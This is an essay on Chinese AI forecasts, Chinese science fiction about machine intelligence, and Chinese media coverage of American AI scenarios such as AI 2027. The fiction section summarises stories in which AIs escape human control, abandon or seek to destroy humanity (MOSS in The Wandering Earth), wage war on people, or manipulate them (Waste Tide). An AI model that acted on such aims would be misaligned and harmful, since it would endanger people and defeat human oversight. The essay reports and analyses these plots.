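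The 2018 report also defines its indicators, so its predictions can be checked. It predicted that the average user would consume 1 GB of mobile data a day in 2025. According to Huawei's later report, people in China used 337.6 billion GB in 2024, or about 0.65 GB a day for each of the country's roughly 1.4 billion people. This is only a rough check, because it compares one country's 2024 figure with a global forecast for 2025. Still, a miss of about a third would be respectable, given that Huawei expected data use to grow thirtyfold.

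Its forecasts about AI look worse, as a comparison with later ones suggests.

| Subject | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Companies using AI | 86% by 2025 | Over 85% by 2035 |
| Homes with robots | 12% worldwide by 2025 | Over 90% in China by 2035 |
| Connections | 100 billion by 2025 | 200 billion by 2030 |
| New vehicles that are electric | Over 50% by 2030 | 82% by 2030 |

Huawei has in effect postponed its forecast for companies using AI by ten years. In 2018 it had years of data on mobile traffic but probably very little on companies' use of AI, which may explain why its traffic forecast held up better. The robot figure also made adoption look higher from the start, because Huawei defined it as all household robots ever sold divided by the number of homes, which includes robots that have since been thrown away.

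Huawei's forecasts can also be too low. The company made the electric vehicle forecast in 2021, according to the news site Huawei Update, and has since raised it sharply.

None of this is Huawei scoring its own forecasts. In the foreword to the 2035 report, David Wang, an executive director, is pleased that some of the company's expectations for 2030 are coming true. He mentions the spread of broadband and intelligence to people, homes and cars, but doesn't list the misses.

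### What a vendor wants to be true

Huawei sells chips, storage, network equipment and energy systems, and it predicts enormous demand for all of them. Its web page for *Intelligent World 2035*, which promotes the company's infrastructure plans, uses "100,000 x" to describe growth in the use of tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process. The full report uses the same multiplier for computing capacity. The two quantities would grow equally only if the computing needed for each token stayed the same.

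Huawei's commercial interest doesn't make its forecasts false, and the company knows more than most outsiders about what customers are ordering and what engineers can build. Its numbers are more useful as evidence of which markets it is preparing for than as estimates of how large those markets will be.

Huawei also prints some opinions that don't help its sales. In a preface to the company's report, Turing Award winner Joseph Sifakis writes that AI is still at an early stage, and that opposing stronger regulation because it might hold back innovation is short-sighted.

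### A list for one year

BAAI, the state-backed laboratory in Beijing, forecasts on a much shorter timescale. According to 环球网's *智源研究院发布2026十大AI技术趋势* (2026), its ten trends for 2026 include world models, humanoid robots in real production and common protocols that let agents work together. BAAI calls 2026 a "key watershed" between technical demonstrations and value at scale.

BAAI's forecast covers only one year, but most of it is hard to check. Its statement in January that humanoid robots were already entering production described the present, and it is unclear what would show that 2026 had not been a watershed. BAAI has less reason than Huawei to exaggerate demand for equipment, though a laboratory benefits when people believe that the field needs a new line of research. Huawei's forecast of 10²⁷ operations per second is more likely to be badly wrong, but it will be easier to check.

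### Three futures and one set of numbers

Probabilities would help with both problems, but these white papers rarely give any. CAICT writes that the chance of events such as AI contributing to chemical or biological weapons is hard to calculate. That is true, but companies still have to decide how much to spend on preventing such events, and even a wide probability range would be some help.

Huawei comes close to a probabilistic forecast when it describes three possible paths for AI over the next decade. Existing methods might keep improving with scale until they produce AGI. They might stall and a new design might replace them. Or progress might reach a long plateau while companies find better uses for existing models. Huawei leans towards the second path, partly because AI has had a revolution about once every ten years since the 1990s, though three revolutions are a small sample.

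It then gives a single figure for computing in 2035, although a plateau would presumably reduce demand. Huawei could have written, for instance, that it saw a 30% chance of a plateau and expected computing to grow only a thousandfold in that case. Customers could have planned for both outcomes, and Huawei could have scored a definite forecast in 2035.

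## How does Chinese science fiction imagine machine intelligence?

Novelists and film-makers have to decide what an AI might want, who could stop it and what would happen if nobody did, questions that a white paper can leave open. Chinese writers were inventing thinking machines well before China had an AI industry. In some of the best-known Chinese works, machines abandon the Earth, start a war of extermination or take over a young woman's mind. These plots are hard to reconcile with how foreign commentators often describe Chinese science fiction, as friendlier to AI than Western fiction.

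### From obedient robots to learning machines

Chinese science fiction began around 1902, in the last years of the Qing dynasty. *The Storytelling Robot* (Fei Dao and Ash, 2025) traces it to reformers who wanted to teach people science. Fei Dao, who writes science fiction and teaches literature in Beijing, says that the writer Lu Xun expected ordinary readers to fall asleep over scientific texts unless they came with a plot.

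At a 2020 seminar, summarised in the Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives in Contemporary Chinese Science Fictions*, the scholar Wu Yan said that Chinese science fiction writers before 1978 hardly distinguished between computers, robots and AI, and made nearly all of them educational and obedient. Ye Yonglie's children's book *Little Smarty Travels to the Future* (1978) is similar in spirit. A boy tours a city where a central system directs driverless traffic, and a guide explains everything he sees. *From Computable Society to Predictive Mutual Alienation*, an essay on Chinese science fiction, links this optimism to the planned economy. Chinese readers already had a government that claimed to coordinate the whole of society, so writers didn't need to justify a computer that did the job well.

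Writers became less comfortable with robots between 1978 and 1983. Wu Yan singles out Xiao Jianheng, who wrote about machines that learn and respond to their surroundings, and Wei Yahua, who asked what morality should govern them. In Wei's best-known story, from 1981, a man marries a robot who obeys him in everything. He loses important papers because she carries out a foolish order, and he ends up wanting a divorce.

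A political campaign against "spiritual pollution" ended a boom in Chinese science fiction in 1983, but AI stories have grown in number and variety since then. Liu Cixin wrote *China 2185*, a novel about digitised minds, in 1989. Recent stories often show people competing with an AI species that might replace them.

The critic Sanfeng told the same seminar that writers have also kept up with the technology. Older AI ran on rules that programmers wrote, while neural networks learn from examples, so authors such as Xia Jia and Hao Jingfang now wonder whether a mind could develop inside one. Sanfeng also noted the enormous influence of *Black Mirror*, a British television series about technology going wrong. This influence alone makes it difficult to treat recent Chinese AI fiction as a separate tradition.

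### MOSS and the people left behind

The most famous Chinese fictional AI is probably MOSS, the computer in *The Wandering Earth* (2019) and its prequel, *The Wandering Earth II* (2023). Guo Fan directed both films, which expand a story by Liu Cixin that has no such computer. The Sun is about to destroy the Earth, so a world government builds thousands of engines to push the planet towards another star, and MOSS runs the space station that guides it.

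In the first film, Jupiter's gravity captures the Earth. MOSS, the space station's computer, concludes that nobody can save the planet. With the world government's authorisation, it puts the crew to sleep and flies away with 300,000 human embryos and a store of seeds, so that humanity can start again elsewhere. A Chinese astronaut, Liu Peiqiang, wants to use the station's fuel to help ignite Jupiter's hydrogen, so that the explosion pushes the Earth away. When MOSS refuses because the odds are hopeless, he sets the computer on fire with vodka and flies the station into the burning hydrogen, which kills him but allows the Earth to escape.

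MOSS has followed its orders throughout. It disagrees with the astronaut about what it means to save humanity. Suppose the rescue has a one in a thousand chance of success. With 3.5 billion people on Earth, attempting it would save 3.5 million on average, more than ten times the number of embryos. But if the goal is for human civilisation to survive at all, leaving will probably achieve it and the rescue attempt will almost certainly fail. MOSS can do the arithmetic correctly and still make a choice that most of the audience would reject.

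At the 2020 seminar, Fei Dao asked what would happen if people taught a real AI to copy the relationship in this film. In his view, people are like parents to AI, because it learns its values from the data they supply. He still thought trust between two kinds of agent with such different values could be extremely difficult.

The prequel makes MOSS more frightening. A computer scientist, Tu Hengyu, uploads a digital copy of his dead daughter to the machine that becomes MOSS, although the government has banned research on digital life. His own digitised mind later helps to save the Earth. But by a scene during the credits, nobody seems to control MOSS. It tells Tu that it was involved in disasters over several decades, and that the best way to preserve human civilisation is to destroy humanity.

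### *Waste Tide* and *The Gate of the Machines*

Chen Qiufan's novel *Waste Tide* (2013) is about people already harmed by technology. Chen based it on the electronic-waste industry near his home town of Shantou, on China's south coast. In the novel, migrant workers take apart the world's discarded devices on a polluted island, where three clans control the trade and an American recycling company wants a share.

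A discarded prosthesis infects Mimi, one of the workers, with a virus descended from secret American military research. After a clan's thugs torture her and leave her for dead, a second personality emerges in her brain. It can control machines and connect the workers' minds, and it helps them rise against the clans. Mimi wants safety and decent treatment, but the second personality has larger ambitions and will use people to achieve them. At the end, Mimi begs a young interpreter who loves her to destroy it. He does, and the damage leaves her with the mind of a small child.

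Nobody designed the intelligence in Chen Qiufan's *Waste Tide* or gave it a goal. It comes from abandoned research, toxic rubbish and cruelty, so no careful engineer had a chance to test it. The local clans and the American company are both to blame, so the novel doesn't fit an account in which the Chinese future is good and the Western one is bad.

In Jiang Bo's *The Gate of the Machines* (2018), a super AI starts a world war to wipe out humanity, according to Liu Cixin's review in the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao (2018). The other two powers are unmodified humans and humans whom machines have altered, and the three sometimes form unstable alliances. Unmodified humans have no chance in battle, so they agree in anguish to merge with machines. The novel ends with some rural tenderness, but the survivors face even harder challenges.

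Liu thinks that people would come under pressure to merge even without a war. Athletes, workers and parents would fear falling behind rivals who had already done it. He mentions people's worry that carbon-fibre legs gave the runner Oscar Pistorius an unfair advantage. People would also have to compete with intelligent machines for jobs, and they might need new bodies to survive environmental damage or changes that an AI had made to the planet for its own convenience. Liu argues that people can't really refuse a society's most important technologies, since almost nobody can live without electricity.

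Liu then raises a problem for his own argument. He thinks a personality depends partly on how the body perceives the world, so someone given a machine body might not remain the same person even if the brain survived, contrary to what many people assume. If he is right, people who merge with machines to survive may lose part of themselves. He nevertheless calls merging a new direction for evolution, hundreds or thousands of times faster than natural evolution, and suggests that it could lead to a more brilliant civilisation. The "Augmented Sapiens" in the Fudan philosophers' 2026 report face much the same choice, though no army of machines forces them to make it.

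*'Gate of the Machines' wins China's highest sci-fi award* (Wu, 2019) reports that the novel won the top prize at China's Galaxy Awards. The judges mentioned the "coldness" of machinery in their citation.

### *AI 2041*: stories with a forecast attached

Chen wrote *AI 2041* (2021) with Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China who now invests in AI. Each of its ten stories is set in a different part of the world, and after each one Lee explains the technology and how he expects it to develop. In a review, Zhao (2022) offered the book as evidence that Chinese science fiction had entered a "Golden Era".

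In "The Golden Elephant", a family in Mumbai buys insurance from a company whose AI reads the data from all their apps. The AI's only objective is to reduce the risk of a claim. When the daughter, Nayana, becomes interested in Sahej, a classmate from a caste that many people still shun, the family's premium begins to rise.

For example, the family might pay 2,000 rupees a month, and the AI might add 100 rupees after each message to Sahej because past records show that girls who defy caste rules suffer more stress and violence. Nayana's mother would see the bill and tell her to stop. The AI would have made it more expensive to defy caste rules, even though no programmer mentioned caste and the AI has no view on who should marry whom. In the story, Nayana decides to see Sahej anyway. In his essay, Lee explains how an AI with one narrow goal can produce such results, and suggests giving it broader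 goals that include people's long-term wellbeing.

Chen wrote darker stories for the same book. In one, workers who have lost their jobs to AI get new jobs that turn out to be simulated. In another, an embittered physicist uses drones to kill some of the world's most powerful people. But in all three stories, people or companies decide how to use the AI, and it doesn't develop a purpose of its own.

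That fits Lee's forecast that AGI was unlikely by 2041. He wrote that it would need about a dozen breakthroughs as important as deep learning, the method behind modern AI, and that the field had managed only one in more than 60 years. Lee counted reasoning among the missing abilities, and AI's mathematical proofs of 2026 make him look too cautious on that point. The book's format lets readers check Lee's essays against what happened, which they can't do with a story about Nayana. It also makes the future seem easier to manage, because an expert offers a remedy after every disaster.

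### A robot who can't choose an ending

In Fei Dao's "The Storytelling Robot", a king who loves stories orders his scientists to build a storytelling machine. It runs out of known tales, learns to invent its own and works out mathematical laws of storytelling that no person can follow. The king instructs it to tell him only the most marvellous tales.

One night the king demands the most marvellous story in the world. The robot describes an invincible army attacking a city with an unbreakable wall, then stops because it has calculated two equally good endings. When the king orders it to pick either one, the robot can't obey both that order and the earlier one, so it shuts down. The scientists repair it but don't dare erase the earlier order, because they would probably erase the stories too. They also report that the robot seems to have developed a principle of its own, and they don't know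 how.

The robot and the king grow old together and become fond of each other. The robot tells him that it suffers because choosing one ending would mean giving up the other. When the king is dying, the robot suggests there could be a third ending, and he replies that the story doesn't need one. The king's son then lets the scientists wipe the robot's memory and put it in a museum.

This is one of the gentlest Chinese AI stories, but it contains several things that worry AI researchers. The robot follows an old instruction too rigidly, nobody can explain its reasoning, and its makers can't correct one fault without destroying everything it has learned. The robot only wants to do its job well, while the people politely do the harm.

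Xia Jia's "Goodnight, Melancholy" is similarly sympathetic. It first appeared in Chinese in 2015, according to Liu's anthology *Broken Stars* (2019). Xia imagines the computing pioneer Alan Turing confiding in a conversation program he has written. He tells it "I love you" and teaches it to say it back. Xia leaves open whether the program understands the phrase.

### Is Chinese fiction friendlier to AI?

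The usual argument contrasts Chinese faith in progress with American fears. openDemocracy's *Understanding China's pragmatic AI optimism* compares *The Terminator* with Chinese stories in which science and mass effort overcome extinction. It also cites a Stanford study in which 84% of people in China said AI excited them, compared with 38% in the United States. Bing Song, who directs the Berggruen Institute's China centre, explains the contrast through philosophy, arguing that Daoist and Buddhist thinkers were used to the idea of living with other intelligent beings, many of them more powerful than people. Big Think objects that early thinkers in those traditions often criticised machines.

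openDemocracy counts *The Wandering Earth* among its optimistic examples and doesn't mention MOSS. The film does celebrate engineering on an enormous scale, but its hero saves the world by burning a computer. It is possible to admire the engines and fear the AI, and the film-makers apparently expected audiences to do both.

This table includes a story by Gu Shi, an urban planner and fiction writer. The story appears in The World of Chinese's *Seven Chinese Sci-Fi Writers You Should Be Reading in 2026* (2026).

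| Work | How the machine treats people | Friendly? |
|---|---|---|
| Ye Yonglie, *Little Smarty* (1978) | Runs a city for them | Yes |
| Wei Yahua's robot wife (1981) | Obeys them, with bad results | Partly |
| Fei Dao, "The Storytelling Robot" (2013) | Entertains and comforts a king | Yes |
| Chen Qiufan, *Waste Tide* (2013) | Helps some and uses them | No |
| Xia Jia, "Goodnight, Melancholy" (2015) | Keeps a lonely man company | Yes |
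| Hao Jingfang, *Humanity's Other Shore* (2017) | Pursues goals they don't share | Partly |
| Jiang Bo, *The Gate of the Machines* (2018) | Tries to exterminate them | No |
| *The Wandering Earth* films (2019, 2023) | Abandons them, then calls for their destruction | No |
| Chen and Lee, *AI 2041* (2021) | Depends on who is using it | Partly |
| Gu Shi, "Choice of the City" (2023) | Leaves the old and sick behind in floods | No |

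Only three of the ten are clearly friendly, and the first of those is a children's book from 1978. A different selection would give different numbers. SHINE's *Science fiction writers imagine an AI future* describes another sample, a 2020 anthology of 14 Chinese stories about AI. AI is a destroyer in some of the stories and an innocent creature in others, but all 14 involve worries about the future.

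Counting likeable machines in Chinese fiction can't show that it is friendlier to AI than Western fiction, which has plenty of them too, including the Minds that run a contented civilisation in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. *Nonhuman Sentience and the SF Other* (Huang, 2024) compares stories by Hao Jingfang with those of the American writer Isaac Asimov and finds almost the reverse of the usual contrast. Asimov's robots become more human and more sympathetic as they develop, while Hao's AI has no emotions and keeps its own values. Asimov wanted to show that fear of robots was irrational, whereas Hao, writing decades later when AI was improving quickly, wanted to show that people were irreplaceable. The difference may have more to do with when they wrote than with which country they came from.

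Two authors are a small sample, and *Sociotechnical Imaginaries in Contemporary Chinese Science Fiction* (Nummi, 2022) examines only two stories. Nummi finds an AI that nobody can explain in one, also by Fei Dao, and an emotionally intelligent AI in the other, "Goodnight, Melancholy". The introduction also describes Han Song's *2066: Red Star over America*, in which China prospers by submitting to an AI that plans everyone's life.

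Publishers also skew readers' impressions of Chinese science fiction. Conn's *Sinofuturism and Chinese Science Fiction* introduces a special issue in which the translator Gwennaël Gaffric says that French publishers ask for Chinese dystopias. There aren't many, partly because dystopias have more trouble with the censors. Foreigners who read only translations may therefore think Chinese writers are more pessimistic than they are, though the books sold in China may understate the writers' pessimism because of censorship.

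The friendliness claim seems fair for the robots of the 1950s to 1970s, and perhaps for public opinion today. The fiction of the past 15 years provides little support for it.

### What makes the stories Chinese?

The claim also assumes that Chinese writers share an outlook, which the writers themselves have debated. At the 2020 seminar, Xia Jia denied that there is any essential "Chineseness" and attributed the differences to China's particular experience of becoming modern. Baoshu, another novelist, accepted the word as a description but didn't want it to become a rule. He thought Chinese history and ideas such as filial piety appeared naturally in many stories.

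Chen was the most torn. He said his generation had begun by imitating Western authors, and that adding Chinese expressions or symbols to a Western form was laboured and superficial. He hoped writers might instead imagine a truly Chinese order of science and technology. Five years later, in *Science Fiction Creation in the Age of AI*, Chen (2025) urged Chinese writers to anchor their work in native traditions and "Eastern wisdom", and to re-establish their "narrative sovereignty". He linked this to a "shared future for humanity", the diplomatic slogan that Fudan's editors also used in introducing RAND's report.

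Chen may have become more confident that such fiction is possible, or he may have chosen language to suit a Chinese academic journal. His two positions are compatible if "Eastern wisdom" means a different idea of technology and not just decorative Chinese imagery.

Huang is sceptical of "Chinese-style" science fiction. She argues that it treats Western work as normal and defines itself by being exotic, so it depends on the West even as it claims independence. Liu Cixin avoids this problem. In Global Times' *Chinese sci-fi literature leader Liu Cixin ponders humanity's future with AI* (2024), he says he doesn't deliberately add Chinese elements, because the disasters in his novels threaten everyone.

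Gaffric points out that foreign reviewers often make a related mistake by treating Liu's novels as the Chinese view of the future. A work of fiction doesn't necessarily represent the views of its author's country or government.

### What the novelists think of real AI

Liu told the Global Times that AI will first replace people in many jobs, and may later approach or surpass human intelligence and change how people understand the world. He would like to write about this, but said AI might replace him before he has the chance. He still calls himself a firm optimist about humanity. He sounded less sure in March 2026, when he told an event in Beijing by video that machines were becoming more intelligent "while humans are growing more disoriented".

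Chen is more comfortable with the technology. He trained a language model on his own writing and used it for the delirious passages of a story about the collapse of human consciousness. At the same event, he said that reality now overtakes science fiction within months, and that writers should rely on what AI can't copy, such as their memories, fears and anger.

Baoshu told Yang (*Writing the future of feelings*, 2025) that technology changes too quickly for near-future stories to stay fresh, and that authors who use AI to write faster may have an unfair advantage. In 2020, he doubted that AI trained to imitate human thinking would produce the "strong AI" of fiction, though he thought a radically different design might.

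Xia Jia has found that she can't write about AI. In *The AI Story Is Not Done*, she describes accepting a commission for an AI story and missing the deadline. During the pandemic she had stopped believing in the perfect systems that such stories need. When a researcher presented mathematical models of epidemic control, she asked how they would keep people one metre apart in a queue, and he had no answer. She concluded that technology advances partly by excluding the questions it can't handle. Her view is the most original of these because she doubts that the world is tidy enough for an all-powerful AI to work, whether kind or cruel.

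### Has any of this influenced policy or engineers?

People often claim that science fiction has influenced the development of AI in China. Cognitive Business News writes that the Chinese government and business leaders use it to inspire innovation and prepare the public for the future, and connects this with China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Feng's *Beyond poetic nostalgia* argues that science fiction can help society assess new technologies and can inspire engineers. This is plausible, but Feng supports the point about engineers with general research rather than a Chinese example. *AI Imaginaries in Asia* (Schneider and Yu, 2025) says that American technology founders often treat novels as blueprints, but this is evidence about California rather than China.

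The historical evidence that science fiction influenced Chinese science is mixed. The essay on computable society draws on the scholar Hua Li, who describes the writers of Ye Yonglie's period as lobbyists for science after the Cultural Revolution. They tried to influence opinion, and the country did invest in science, but its leaders had their own economic reasons. Noema's *The Ancient Imagination Behind China's AI Ambition* reports that supporters of AI founded China's national AI association in 1981 partly to separate the field from pseudoscience and science fiction.

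The English novelist Neil Gaiman has often said that at a convention in China in 2007, he asked an official why the Party now approved of science fiction. The official told him that a delegation had visited companies such as Apple and Google and learned that their inventors had read science fiction when young. If the account is accurate, officials hoped that the genre would produce more inventive engineers, but his story doesn't show that they took any ideas about AI from novels.

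There is one clear link between a fictional machine and a real one. In February 2023, a month after *The Wandering Earth II* opened, researchers at Fudan University released one of China's first public rivals to ChatGPT and named it MOSS, after the film's computer, even though that character recommends destroying humanity. The name is only slight evidence of the film's influence on their work, because they were already language model researchers.

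There is better evidence that officials have tried to influence writers. Gaffric says that after Liu Cixin won the 2015 Hugo Award, an international science fiction prize, officials told Chinese science fiction authors to praise the "Chinese dream".

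## How do Chinese media retell American AI scenarios?

Chinese readers also get stories about superintelligence from the United States. Summaries of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which Chinese spies steal an American model, appeared on Chinese news sites, blogs and video platforms within days of its release. Most Chinese retellings of these stories keep the technology and the warnings, but many leave out China. Two studies examined the coverage, one soon after *AI 2027* came out and the other a year later.

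### Nine items, then sixty-one

*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* (2025) draws on a search of news outlets, forums, video platforms, microblogs and personal blogs for material from 4 to 7 April 2025. It describes nine items in detail: an article on two large news sites, a forum thread, two videos and five posts on blogs and other sites. Five discuss rivalry between the United States and China.

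Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, did the larger study as a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and AI Frontiers published it in May 2026. He analysed 61 mainland sources on four American essays: *AI 2027*; Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*; *Superintelligence Strategy* by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang; and Anthropic head Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which describes the main risks of powerful AI.

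| Essay | View of US–China relations | Chinese articles | Share mentioning US–China competition | Estimated readership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | America should keep its lead through an AI "Manhattan Project" | 13 | Not given | Hundreds of thousands |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | States may deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 | Not given | Hundreds of thousands |
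| *AI 2027* | The two countries race, with disastrous results in one ending | Over 20 | 60% | Over 1 million |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | Democracies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) | Over 20 | 18% | Over 1 million |

Duff classed 85% of the sources as neutral, meaning that they took no position on the essay's content. He describes the coverage overall as serious and sympathetic, and some of it certainly was. The WeChat account AI Era called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although he wants to stop China from buying advanced chips. But a neutral summary is weak evidence of sympathy, since a writer can summarise an argument without believing it.

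Only 43% of the articles on the four essays, about 26, mentioned US–China competition, usually in passing. If each article dealt with only one essay, roughly half of those on Aschenbrenner's and Hendrycks's essays must have mentioned it, so the coverage of Amodei's essay was unusual in how little it mentioned the competition. One likely reason is that China is easier to remove from his essay, which discusses the CCP mainly in one of its five sections, whereas China is a main character in *AI 2027*.

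Neither study compares Chinese coverage with coverage elsewhere. An American technology site might also skip the geopolitics in a short summary, so the 43% can't be used to measure censorship, and the edits are better evidence of it.

### Hardly any readers, or a million?

Researchers concluded in 2025 that audience engagement was low "across the board". This is easier to reconcile than it looks with Duff's estimate that *AI 2027* had probably reached more than a million readers.

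The first study counted views within about two weeks of publication, and many of its items came from people with small followings. One video had 105 views, another had 844, and a blog post had 24. But even this study found one large audience, for a thread on the question-and-answer site Zhihu that had 155,480 views.

It also had no readership figures for the article most likely to have been popular. AI Era, which has millions of followers, wrote that article, and the news sites Sina Finance and The Paper republished it. Duff's study covered more than 20 articles on *AI 2027* and another year of views. Twenty articles averaging 50,000 views would reach a million, and most of his sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views.

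A million views come from fewer than a million people if some of them read several articles, and even a million people would be a small audience for China.

### A timeline without China

AI Era published its article less than a day after *AI 2027* came out, with a headline about a "doomsday timeline" in which humans become NPCs, the background characters in a video game. The table shows the 2025 researchers' translation of the article's timeline beside the chapter headings of *AI 2027* up to September 2027. Chapters about China or national security are in bold.

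| Date | Original heading | Timeline on Sina Finance and The Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Mid 2025 | Stumbling Agents | Missing |
| Late 2025 | The World's Most Expensive AI | The world's most expensive AI is born |
| Early 2026 | Coding Automation | Programming becomes automated |
| Mid 2026 | **China Wakes Up** | Missing |
| Late 2026 | AI Takes Some Jobs | AI replaces some jobs |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 Never Finishes Learning | Missing |
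| February 2027 | **China Steals Agent-2** | Missing |
| March 2027 | Algorithmic Breakthroughs | Algorithmic breakthrough; Agent-2 is born |
| April 2027 | Alignment for Agent-3 | Missing |
| May 2027 | **National Security** | Missing |
| June 2027 | Self-improving AI | AI learns to improve itself and catches up with human researchers |
| July 2027 | The Cheap Remote Worker | AGI is achieved |
| August 2027 | **The Geopolitics of Superintelligence** | Missing |
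| September 2027 | Agent-4, the Superhuman AI Researcher | Agent-4 surpasses human AI researchers |

AI Era's summary omits seven of the 14 chapters, including all four in bold and three of the other ten. If AI Era had chosen the seven at random, the chance of omitting all four in bold would have been about 3.5%.

The Chinese version also gets the timeline wrong. In the original, Agent-2 already exists in January, and the March breakthroughs produce Agent-3. In the Chinese version, Agent-2 is created in March, so there is no Agent-2 for Chinese spies to steal in February. This may just be carelessness.

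Removing China takes away much of the plot's logic, since the Americans keep developing AI because they fear losing to China. Without that rivalry, AI simply gets stronger each month until, in December, humans have only "a few months left" to control their future. A Chinese reader would learn that superintelligence might be uncontrollable, but not that competition between governments could cause this.

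The cuts also removed material that Beijing might have liked. In the August chapter, China has reason to want an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats fail, and the White House asks the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centres. An editor who only wanted to protect China's image could have kept these passages, so AI Era seems to have avoided the subject altogether.

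Other writers probably copied from AI Era's article. Several Chinese items describe the 71-page report as having 76 pages, the number in AI Era's headline. One of them, a post on the small site Yumiok, also leaves out China. One editor's choices can therefore appear in several items, so the nine items are not nine independent decisions.

### Amodei without the Communist Party

Duff found that Chinese versions of Amodei's essay edited it in various ways. The account 硅星GenAI summarised the danger of people using AI to seize power only in general terms. A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities", a phrase that fits the United States government equally well.

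The financial news service Wallstreetcn published what it called a full translation. Duff reports that it left out only the paragraph naming the CCP as a threat. But the English version of the article, *Human civilization faces the most severe test* (2026), has further gaps.

Amodei lists four ways AI could strengthen a dictatorship: autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice. Wallstreetcn's list omits surveillance, so only two items come before strategic advice, but that item still refers to "the three aforementioned strategies".

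Amodei then lists the actors who worry him "in order of severity", with the CCP first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI. Wallstreetcn deleted the CCP but kept the phrase about severity, so its list starts with democracies. Someone who read only this version would think that Amodei fears democratic governments more than authoritarian ones, which is the opposite of his view.

The passage on chips is the most confusing. Amodei writes that America should absolutely not sell chips, chip-making tools or data centres to the CCP. Wallstreetcn's version omits that sentence but keeps his criticism of the arguments for "this sale", without saying what would be sold or to whom.

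However, Wallstreetcn left in some sensitive material, including the claims that China is several years behind in producing advanced chips and that there is no reason to boost its AI industry. The text even lists Taiwan among the democracies that need defending, which contradicts one of Beijing's firmest positions. Unlike most of the missing passages, these do not name the CCP, so a hurried editor may have looked mainly for the Party's name.

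A Techub News summary on a Hong Kong financial site includes Amodei's proposal to slow down "authoritarian regimes" (专制政权) by denying them chips, without naming the regimes, though most readers could presumably tell which ones he means.

### Ways to tell the whole story

The most faithful of the nine early retellings of *AI 2027* was a short post on Juejin, a site for programmers, titled "AI 2027: A Science Fiction Article". The blogger covered the race, the theft of the model, Taiwan and both endings. The 2025 researchers think that calling it science fiction let the blogger discuss these subjects safely. This is plausible, but the post had only 24 views after two weeks, so it may have stayed online because hardly anyone saw it.

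Another blogger, Liu Wei, wrote about Chinese espionage and a Chinese AI that betrays its creators. Liu thinly disguised China's name as 东大 ("East Big"). The blog runs on WordPress, which is difficult to use inside China, so Liu may live abroad. Liu also left out the slowdown ending, which made the scenario look more hopeless than it is.

On Tencent News, Liu Pangpang kept the line about China waking up in mid-2026 and added a joke: "haven't we already awakened ahead of schedule?" The rest of the post doesn't mention a Chinese company or a theft.

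A writer can also set a new scenario in China. The East is Read's *THE 2028 CHINESE INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* looks back on an economy with more than 120 million manufacturing workers but only about 30 million people in competitive, highly skilled office jobs. A much larger group worked for the government and state-owned companies, where paper documents and secrecy rules kept AI out. These details would matter in any forecast of unemployment in China, and a writer can't get them by abridging an American story.

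### Who decides what to cut?

Self-censorship is the most likely explanation, according to both studies. The 2025 researchers suggest that writers avoid some subjects for fear of losing their accounts, or worse. Duff notes that all four essays appear to be freely accessible in mainland China and that some Chinese sources discuss the difficult passages openly. If the state had ordered everyone to remove China from these stories, the results would probably be more uniform, and Wallstreetcn would hardly have kept the lines about Taiwan.

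That is evidence against a general order from the state, but it is less useful for working out who makes the decision inside a publication. AI Era's article names both the account and its editorial department, so a cautious writer, a nervous editor or a house rule could each have produced the same timeline. The 2025 researchers couldn't determine which of these was responsible, and they couldn't rule out an instruction from higher up in that one case.

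Duff adds that readers may care more about new technology than about geopolitics. This would help explain why *Superintelligence Strategy*, which is mostly about deterrence, attracted only six articles. It could also explain some omissions that look political. For example, one of the two videos is a 46-minute excerpt containing the first four sections of a three-hour interview with two of the scenario's creators. It ends before the section on the race with China, which the 2025 researchers see as an editorial choice to avoid sensitive subjects. But the excerpt also leaves out a later section about whether superintelligence can transform science, so the uploader may just have stopped early.

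Self-censorship by writers or editors is much the best explanation for the edits to Amodei's essay. Readers' tastes can't explain them, because replacing "CCP" with "large state entities" doesn't make a translation shorter or more exciting, and a publisher that prints almost all of a 19,000-word essay isn't worried about boring people. For short summaries, self-censorship and catering to readers probably both matter, and it's hard to say how much.

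Coverage of a different American event fits this explanation. In April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on existential risk with Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. A prominent Chinese commentary, which several sites republished, emphasised Sanders's worries about extinction and his proposal for a treaty like the Cold War nuclear agreements. The commentary was also about geopolitics, but it presented China as a partner.

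The 2025 researchers hoped censorship might reveal official thinking. If Beijing came to see AGI as a security priority, they expected it to block foreign forecasts more consistently, tighten control of domestic discussion and promote its own story. They also suggested that censors had ignored *AI 2027* because few people were reading it. Duff's readership figures weaken that suggestion, because the scenario stayed accessible after it reached a large audience. He concluded that China had no coherent official narrative about transformative AI. But the availability of an English website is weak evidence either way, because a government secretly racing to build such AI might leave the site unblocked to avoid drawing attention to the subject.

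### What Zhihu users objected to

The Zhihu thread from April 2025 is the best evidence of how Chinese readers who knew the whole plot reacted. It had at least 36 answers, many by people who seem to have read the English original.

Many commenters objected to *AI 2027*'s portrayal of China as the antagonist. One user called it "full of anti-China sentiments" and asked why former OpenAI employees should hate China when, by that user's figure, 28% of OpenAI's staff were Chinese immigrants. Hu Yiming linked the scenario to an "AGI Manhattan Consensus" in OpenAI's circles, and criticised the scenario's treatment of chip controls and its assumptions about how hard it is to align AI with human goals. Two others dismissed the scenario as "semi-science fiction" and suspected that it was really meant to influence American policy. A few gave nationalist responses, wanting Beijing to take Taiwan or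 be tougher on Washington.

The complaint has some basis, because the Chinese are the thieves in *AI 2027*. But the Americans are hardly heroes in the ending where they race on. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues also describe the scenario as their best guess, based on trends, wargames and expert feedback. That doesn't answer the suspicion about motives, because a sincere forecast can still be useful to people who want tighter export controls.

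Some users were less hostile. One took the forecast more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had done well. In a later discussion that Duff quotes, another compared humanity to passengers deciding where to eat while the front of their car hangs over a cliff.

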